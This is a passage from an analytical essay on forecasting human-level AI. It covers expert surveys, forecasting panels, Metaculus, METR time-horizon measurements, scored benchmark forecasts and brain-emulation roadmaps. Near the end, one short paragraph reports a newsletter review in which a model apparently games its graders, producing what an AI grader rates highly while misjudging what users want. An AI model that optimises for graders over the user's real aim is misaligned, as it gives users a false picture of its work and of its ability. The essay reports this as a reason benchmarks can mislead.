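These last two explanations fit the evidence best, but separating them would take an experiment that the survey didn't include. AI Impacts could ask half of the HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first, and half of the FAOL respondents for a date without mentioning any particular jobs. If the first change moved HLMI forecasts decades later, the prompts would be responsible. If neither change made much difference, misreading feasibility as adoption would be the more likely cause.

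For now, quoting 2042 alone misrepresents what the researchers believe. Grace acknowledged this in 2022, writing that her headline figure was "biasedly not including" the FAOL answers. A reader who sees the two questions as imperfect measures of one event can average the two forecasts, which for the latest round would give a median between 2042 and 2098.

### Who replies

In the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. The response rate in 2023 was 15%, and a commenter on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argued that this was too low to trust the results. Researchers who weren't worried about AI might have ignored the invitation, and they might have given different answers.

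AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that critics have underestimated the method, perhaps because the organisation described it too briefly in 2022. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also tested for bias in who took part. Such tests can compare respondents with non-respondents only on facts the organisers already know, such as where someone works, so they can't show what non-respondents think about HLMI.

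According to Portfolio, the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its sample from. If their staff expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the true median for the whole field would be earlier than 2042, but it would be later if people who expect HLMI sooner are more likely to reply. Nobody has measured the size of either effect.

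Forecasts from different groups of experts can differ by a decade. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people who had attended conferences on AGI gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, while a group of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050. In the 2023 round, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

A looser definition makes the dates much earlier. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on a Romanian technology site, reports a poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18%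 must therefore have believed both that AGI needed a breakthrough and that it either existed already or would arrive within five years. The two answers are hard to reconcile for those who thought it already existed. The poll is too small to be strong evidence, but it shows that many researchers would accept a claim of AGI long before a claim of HLMI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

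The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which avoids one weakness of the AI Impacts surveys. Members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly answer new questions and give written reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) analyses their forecasts and 1.7 million words of these explanations.

Karger and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from the uncertainty that each expert expressed. So even if discussion brought every expert to the same central estimate, about half of the variation would remain. The researchers also found that most of the forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI laboratories were predicting.

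In April and May 2026 the institute asked about AGI, which it defines in terms of non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

The assumption makes a large difference. A single forecaster who gave both of the experts' answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. Her unconditional probability would reach 50% only after 2050, when her conditional probability reached 62.5%. The institute's figures are medians over many people, so this calculation is only a rough guide to the panel, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result.

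Like the AGI question, an earlier question asked the panel about its own future opinion. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what panelists would say had happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. A reader objected, and the institute corrected the description.

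These dates are odd compared with those from AI Impacts. HLMI includes physical work and must beat every human worker, so it should be harder to reach than AGI as the institute defines it. Yet the researchers gave a median of 2042 for HLMI, while the panel gave 2050 for the easier milestone. Requiring a majority of the panel to agree might account for a few years of the difference. The two groups also contain different people, and the panel answered more than a year later, with more recent evidence. If anything, the comparison supports the suspicion that many HLMI respondents had something less demanding in mind than the definition they read.

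### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site provides a continuous record of their opinion. According to the review by 80,000 Hours, the median forecast for the harder of Metaculus's two AGI questions was about 50 years away in 2020. By December 2024, the median forecast was 2031, and forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

The median forecast for the "first general AI system" has since moved later. On 26 July 2026 it was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800. The harder milestone was forecast to be between six and seven years away in both December 2024 and July 2026, so its date moved later almost as fast as time passed.

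Part of that change is expected when a possible year passes without the milestone, as in the invented forecast above. But new evidence also arrived during those 19 months, and the forecasters cannot have thought it brought the system much closer than they had expected. The model-car test may be the reason, since someone who became more optimistic about office work and less optimistic about robots could reasonably move this date later.

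Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets and models based on computing power both centre on the 2030s, while the 2023 survey of researchers gave 2047. Anyone can join Metaculus, and people who spend their free time forecasting AGI may already expect it soon. But they have a record of scored forecasts on other subjects, which most AI researchers lack. Most of those questions resolved within a few years, so the record is weak evidence that they can predict an unprecedented event a decade away.

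### How past forecasts have fared

The obvious test of long-range forecasts is to wait. Few are old enough, and most of the old ones are informal predictions by individuals.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. People would produce this pattern if they chose dates near enough to be interesting and far enough away to be safe. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts gave similar dates, but Grace later traced that result to a mistake in their spreadsheet, and they agreed with her.

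Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate when they conclude, as they often do from such records, that AI researchers have always promised human-level AI within twenty years. In his account, the excitement peaked between 1956 and 1973, and even then some of the famous predictions were more careful than later writers admit. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might come soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialist rules to narrow commercial problems.

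His reply weakens the argument that today's forecasts must be wrong because earlier ones were. It doesn't show that experts can forecast the date, because making no predictions for decades isn't evidence of accuracy. The survey that Michie reported in 1973 is a slightly better test, because it recorded the whole range of opinion. The majority expected success within 50 years, by the early 2020s. They were probably too optimistic, though someone using a loose enough definition of success could call the later dates close. The rest may still prove right or too pessimistic.

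Individual predictions are also a biased sample of what experts think. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people and found that the surveys gave median dates roughly a decade later. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in 2090.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several alarming statements from November 2026, including Kokotajlo's fear that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, "will be happening in 2027 after all". The article adds that these people belong to a small circle, two of them married to each other, and that most of the circle expects the worst dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Three predictions from people who discuss the evidence together every week carry less weight than three independent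 ones. The people quoted may still be right, and they had seen almost two years of AI progress that respondents to AI Impacts' latest survey had not.

The accuracy of short-range forecasts has so far done little to show whose long-range forecasts are right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later predicted 2025's developments slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's AI systems and still disagree widely about how far those systems will be from HLMI.

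### How much weight opinions deserve

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the economic and political influences on progress. Some answers look like impressions rather than calculations. In the 2016 survey, the median answers for when FAOL would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Detailed reasoning about occupations such as surgeon and truck driver would be unlikely to produce such round numbers.

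AI Impacts' 2023 survey had nearly four times as many respondents as the one before, so it estimated the average researcher's view more precisely. But a larger sample doesn't reduce disagreement among researchers or correct a mistake that most of them share. The respondents had all watched the same chatbots appear in the same year, so their shift towards earlier dates was closer to a common reaction than to thousands of independent discoveries.

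The surveys are much better evidence about researchers' opinions. The forecast date for HLMI moved much earlier between 2022 and 2023 whichever question format AI Impacts used, so researchers really had come to expect advanced AI sooner. A government can also use the surveys to reject the claim that only a few enthusiasts take early dates seriously, since the combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. But changing the question can move the median by half a century, so it would be a mistake to plan as though researchers had agreed on 2042.

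## Benchmark thresholds: measured trends and scored forecasts

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI, but a forecast of a benchmark score can be settled within a year or two. For example, "An AI system will score at least 90% on this set of problems by the end of 2027" specifies the tasks, the threshold and the deadline. Since 2021 AI has passed most of the thresholds in the best-known forecasting exercises earlier than the forecasters expected, sometimes by years. It is much less clear what passing a threshold implies about human-level AI, because systems that complete long tasks in tests still fail at many shorter jobs inside the companies that build them.

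### Extending a line of scores

Forecasters usually plot the best score against time and extend the line, so the date they get depends heavily on the line's shape. Suppose the best system scored 10% on a benchmark at the start of 2025 and 20% at the start of 2026. A straight line through those scores reaches 90% at the start of 2033. But scores can't pass 100%, and they usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

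On the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, the odds of success (the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing) grow by a constant factor each year. In this example the odds rose from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. At that rate they take another 4.4 years to reach 9, which corresponds to a score of 90%, so the same two scores now give a forecast of mid-2030.

Experienced forecasters underestimate small percentage-point gains. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), the founder of 80,000 Hours, reviews his own predictions and those of several other groups. He admits that he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

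Saturation limits how far ahead anyone can forecast with a single benchmark. Once the best systems score close to 100%, scores can barely rise, and researchers replace the test with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can forecast how the AI systems of 2035 will score, because nobody has built a test hard enough for them. One benchmark is also a poor guide to another. Someone who studied speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted those of 2015, but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

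### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem by scoring tasks of very different difficulty in one unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first timed people on three sets of tasks, mostly in software. The shortest tasks are 66 single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, and the longest are research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. People with relevant expertise attempted each task, and METR defined its length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long.

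METR then gives the same tasks to AI models, without a time limit. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a k of about 0.58. On the same curve Claude Opus 4.5 would complete about 71% of one-hour tasks and 22% of tasks that take a 40-hour week.

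The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates. If the horizon grows exponentially, the points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope gives the doubling time. In 2025 METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

All of this depends on human time being a fair measure of difficulty for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a post on Gary Marcus's newsletter, calls that premise flawed. It praises METR's tasks, including a payment-processing program that took experts an average of almost 24 hours, but objects that AI systems have also failed at things people do in seconds, such as finding the r's in "strawberry". METR's own post on the paper (2025) reports that, across its tasks, the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. Models at the time completed almost 100%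 of the tasks that took people less than four minutes. That justifies the measure for tasks like METR's but gives no reason to expect the same relationship in cooking or contract negotiation.

### From 16 hours to a working month

In March 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. A full-time working month is about 167 hours. Growing from 16 hours to a month would require a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. The table shows how much the date of reaching a one-month horizon depends on the doubling time.

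| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Later estimates by Anthropic and others | 13.5 months | About May 2027 |
| 207 days | Close to the long-run trend METR found in 2025 | 23 months | February 2028 |

Forecasters have mostly moved towards the faster rates. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. They concede that the trend "has its flaws" but consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

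The starting point is also uncertain. Sixteen hours was a lower bound, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above it are unreliable with the current tasks. If the true figure in March was 32 hours, one fewer doubling is needed, and the three waits shorten to 7, 9.5 and 16 months.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't in order to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The interval spans 3.7 doublings, more than the number needed to get from 16 hours to a working month.

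The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January after revising its task suite, and the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, but the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. The revision shortened the time needed for 3.4 doublings from 18 months to under 15.

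*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The re-analysis used 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from the data. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

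The dates suggest that this is not a reason to distrust the recent acceleration. By Lee's figures, the leading horizon rose from 4 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) to 40 minutes (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), doubling about every six months, mostly across the easy stretch. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every three and a half months across the harder stretch. If Fithian is right, METR's graph would overstate progress in the first period and understate it in the second, though the 12-hour estimate is noisy.

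METR's suite is nearly exhausted, so some forecasters estimate horizons indirectly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. Among the models METR has tested, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a doubling about every four months. This agrees with the direct estimates, but the rule comes from models that METR could still measure, and nobody knows whether it holds for more capable ones. The rate of growth may not be steady either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025.

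METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially. Estimates are a weaker basis than timings, but timing a month-long task would mean paying several experts to work on it for a month, then doing the same for dozens more tasks.

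### Forecasts that have come due

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised an early test of benchmark forecasting in 2021. He had professional forecasters predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in video and classify images altered to fool them.

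The following year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts made predictions, then argued in teams to try to change one another's minds. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

The institute's standing panel of experts has also forecast benchmark scores since 2025. Todd, who joined the panel that August, gives his predictions for the end of 2026 on two benchmarks, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for AI systems, and LiveCodeBench Pro uses problems from programming contests. Todd's forecasts were higher than most, so the typical panelist missed by more than he did.

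| Forecast | Forecasters | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in video, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Superforecasters | 2.3% chance | Reached July 2025 |
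| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Subject experts | 8.6% chance | Reached July 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most panelists | 3 hours | Passed by spring 2026 |

The forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were furthest off on MATH. They expected the best score to pass 50% in 2025, and it did so in 2022. But they overestimated progress on the altered images.

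Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 97.6% in September 2026, whereas Todd gives 94% for the same month. Epoch AI's figure is for Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and Todd's appears to be for the first three tiers. Epoch AI also corrected the benchmark in June, after finding errors in 42% of the problems, so the scores for 2025 and September 2026 come from different versions. Even so, the slow forecasts were too low, because the 40% score at the end of 2025 was already above Todd's prediction for a year later.

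Accounts of the 80% horizon also differ. Todd says AI reached three hours in April 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a post on the writer Ramez Naam's website, gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. METR tested that model in March and added it to its chart in May. Whichever month is right, AI passed the threshold at least seven months before the end of the year.

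A single miss is fairly weak evidence against a forecaster. The Olympiad result favours the subject experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 8.6 to 2.3, or just under four, so a reader who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much would now trust the two groups about equally. The panel's misses also aren't independent. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and that one misjudgement made his forecasts for both mathematics and programming too low.

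### An unsolved problem, and claims to have solved it

AI Impacts' surveys include a much harder mathematical milestone, solving a "long-standing unsolved" problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues reported a forecast of an even chance that this would be feasible within 27 years, or by 2050. The equivalent forecast for proving publishable theorems was 22 years. According to Todd, the forecast for the unsolved problem was about 2054 a year later.

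The forecast for research mathematics is hard to reconcile with the same survey's HLMI forecast of 2042. A machine that does every task better than people would also do research mathematics better, yet the combined answers put research mathematics 12 years later than HLMI.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody has formally validated the proof, and Todd thinks that could take several years. In October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI says the rest could contain errors. Todd is therefore repeating OpenAI's claim about its own product when he writes that AI "had solved" hundreds of open problems.

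The newsletter *AI #196* reported in November that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium problem, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This claim also lacks independent confirmation, but the proof should be quicker to check than an ordinary one because a computer verifies the steps. Mathematicians then need to check only that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption.

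If either proof holds up, the survey date was wrong by more than 25 years. If neither does, whether it was wrong depends on the other manuscripts and on which problems count as "such as" a Millennium problem. The claims are already evidence against the view that AI would not produce a serious candidate for decades. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

### Which forecasters came closest

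Todd compares groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. He judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when company heads said something would happen within six months, it usually took between six and eighteen.

That rule is more generous than it sounds. If something predicted to take six months takes eighteen, the forecast is wrong by a factor of three. An error of that size matters little for the next product, but it would turn "AGI in three years" into nine. Todd is also judging his own forecasts, since he belongs to the panel he discusses. The ranking is evidence about who anticipated a fast 18 months, and a slower period might reverse it. Epoch AI compared forecasts for 2025 and found no significant advantage for people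 with short timelines.

Other forecasts have been too fast. A chart in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. The last reliable measurement, from March, was 16 hours or more, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful models now available. Todd also now thinks that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July.

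Even that was higher than the $90 billion that superforecasters had expected for the two companies by the end of the year. They did much better on the wider economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Many of the same people had underestimated benchmark scores. Anyone who had predicted economic change from the actual scores, without allowing for a gap between the two, would probably have made a worse economic forecast than they did.

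### Test items and the software around the model

Some of the gap comes from errors in the tests. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly loses the mark. The original FrontierMath had errors in as many as 42% of its problems, so the highest achievable score may have been well below 100%. A forecast of "90% by 2027" could have failed even if AI systems had learned to solve 90% of the problems by then. Correcting the errors removed that limit but also changed the milestone partway through the forecast period.

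A score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on its puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing long conversations. A forecasting question about when AI would reach 90% would therefore have resolved that day only if it counted results from the second harness.

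The right choice of harness depends on the purpose of the forecast. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models. The better harness is more relevant to forecasting what customers could do with Astra, since they can use such tools too. The choice must stay the same throughout a long trend, or a change in software will look like a jump in intelligence.

Extrapolation would have been little help in forecasting scores on ARC-AGI-3, because forecasters had only one data point when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March. The best score was 0.5% then and 30% by late July.

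### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate is convenient for measurement because the curve is steepest there and the estimate is most precise. Whether that rate is useful in practice depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. Suppose a person needs five hours for a task that an AI completes half the time. If checking the result takes half an hour, trying the AI first takes her three hours on average, because she always spends the half hour checking and has a 50% chance of then having to do the whole task herself. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI.

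Work that nobody will check needs a higher success rate, so the relevant horizon is far shorter. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', while its 50% horizon was more than ten times as long. Extending its fitted logistic curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds, which must be too short, since weaker models had already completed almost all tasks of up to four minutes. The curve describes the middle of the range well enough to compare models, but it is a poor guide to the near-certain success that many jobs require.

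### Test tasks and paid work

METR's own paper lists ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program can score all of them, so they leave little room for judgement about what a good answer would be. None involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require the careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, Witkin quotes the list and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers.

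His conclusion doesn't account for the evidence AI companies have begun to gather on how test tasks relate to real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October the agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their performance at work was far below the 16 hours that METR measured in its tests.

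Agents' success rates vary so much by type of work that no single time horizon could describe them all. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from the same report, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

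*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents complete real tasks with 80% reliability at lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for impossible assignments and faulty tools. Task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of that difference arises because METR bases its task lengths on skilled programmers who are new to the problem, while someone who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. If they are ten times as fast, the unexplained gap shrinks to a factor of about four at Google and three at OpenAI.

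The effect on a timeline depends on whether the rest of the gap stays constant. If it stays at 33-fold, real work would trail the benchmark trend by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If real work improves more slowly than the benchmark trend, the delay keeps growing. The post argues that this is happening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

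A rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks supports that at 80% success, but much less so at 50%. If we treat the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoint of each range, and fit METR's curve through them, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, doubling every five months. Both 80% figures are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the data, and all four figures depend on OpenAI's estimates of human time. Still, the pattern would make sense if agents were learning to do longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A forecaster could then use something close to METR's trend for AI that helps supervised researchers, but should expect a longer wait for AI that replaces them.

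METR has also compared AI agents with people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI achieves more for the money below that budget, and the person does above it. METR tested six AI models on a public contest in which entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, and METR gave the AI models up to $10,000 per attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300.

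The contest is a hard test because METR started the models from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. But it measures how well models make progress when many ideas fail, which a pass mark doesn't show. People in the contest spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and the research that would speed up AI development also involves a lot of failed ideas.

Training may also widen the gap by teaching models to satisfy their graders. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's latest flagship, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. The review says that most user feedback was negative despite strong benchmark results. This is one commentator's impression of a new product, but it fits how developers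 train such models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and benchmarks are also easiest to build.

METR's November update included tasks that a computer can't easily mark. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that automated research would need this kind of judgement to decide which experiments are worth running. That judgement may improve as quickly as coding did, but forecasters can't calculate a rate of improvement from a count of zero useful evaluations.

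## Brain-simulation milestones

Simulating a mouse-level intelligence, the last of Pace's three examples, could mean running a model of a mouse's brain or building an AI as capable as a mouse. People often confuse both with mapping a mouse's brain, which only the brain model would require. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of worms and flies, but nobody has built a computer model that can do everything either animal does. An optimistic estimate from 2026 puts the first convincing model of a human brain in the late 2040s, later than many forecasts of human-level AI.

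### Maps, emulations and mouse-level AI

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one slice to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The finished map shows one brain at one moment and does not simulate its activity.

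A whole brain emulation is a running program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which gives them by any means that works. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably invent an answer to a question about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

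An AI could match a mouse's abilities without copying any part of its brain, so progress in mapping brains is a poor guide to when AI will reach that milestone. To compare the two, developers would need tests that both can take, such as finding food in an unfamiliar maze, and would have to give the AI a real or simulated body.

An emulation forecast also has to specify how complete the model must be. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons, but their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, requires 95% of the neurons and 95% of the brain's volume. Neither threshold includes a test of behaviour. A usable forecasting question might be when a model wired from a scan of one mouse, with at least 90% of its neurons, will learn a new maze in no more trials than live mice need.

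### Copying intelligence without explaining it

Human brains already do the thinking that human-level AI would have to do. An accurate enough simulation of a brain should do it too, even if nobody could explain how the brain produces that thinking.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue that copying a brain requires a database of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a particular piece of cortex is organised as it is. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing how its processor handles bits, without understanding the programs people run on it. They concede that researchers would still need some understanding to know which data to collect and to test whether the model works.

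Their argument assumes what they call scale separation: at some level of detail, the finer workings affect behaviour only in ways that a simpler rule can capture. Computers have such a level, since an emulator can track bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids don't, because small eddies affect larger ones at every scale. If brains resemble turbulence in this respect, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

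### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into three capabilities:

- scanning a brain finely enough to follow its thinnest fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across
- translating the images into a model by tracing cells, identifying synapses (the connections between neurons) and estimating how each part behaves
- simulating the model on a computer, with a virtual body and surroundings

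The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail because nobody knew how much the model would need. The two coarsest have no date because their computing needs were unknown. The finest, which includes quantum effects, has no date either. The table gives dates for the other eight, assuming a project has $1 million to spend on a computer that runs a human brain in real time.

| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Date, supercomputer trend | Date, ordinary computer trend |
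|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when they fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within parts of each neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Also neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |
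| 9 | Also where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2063 | 2119 |
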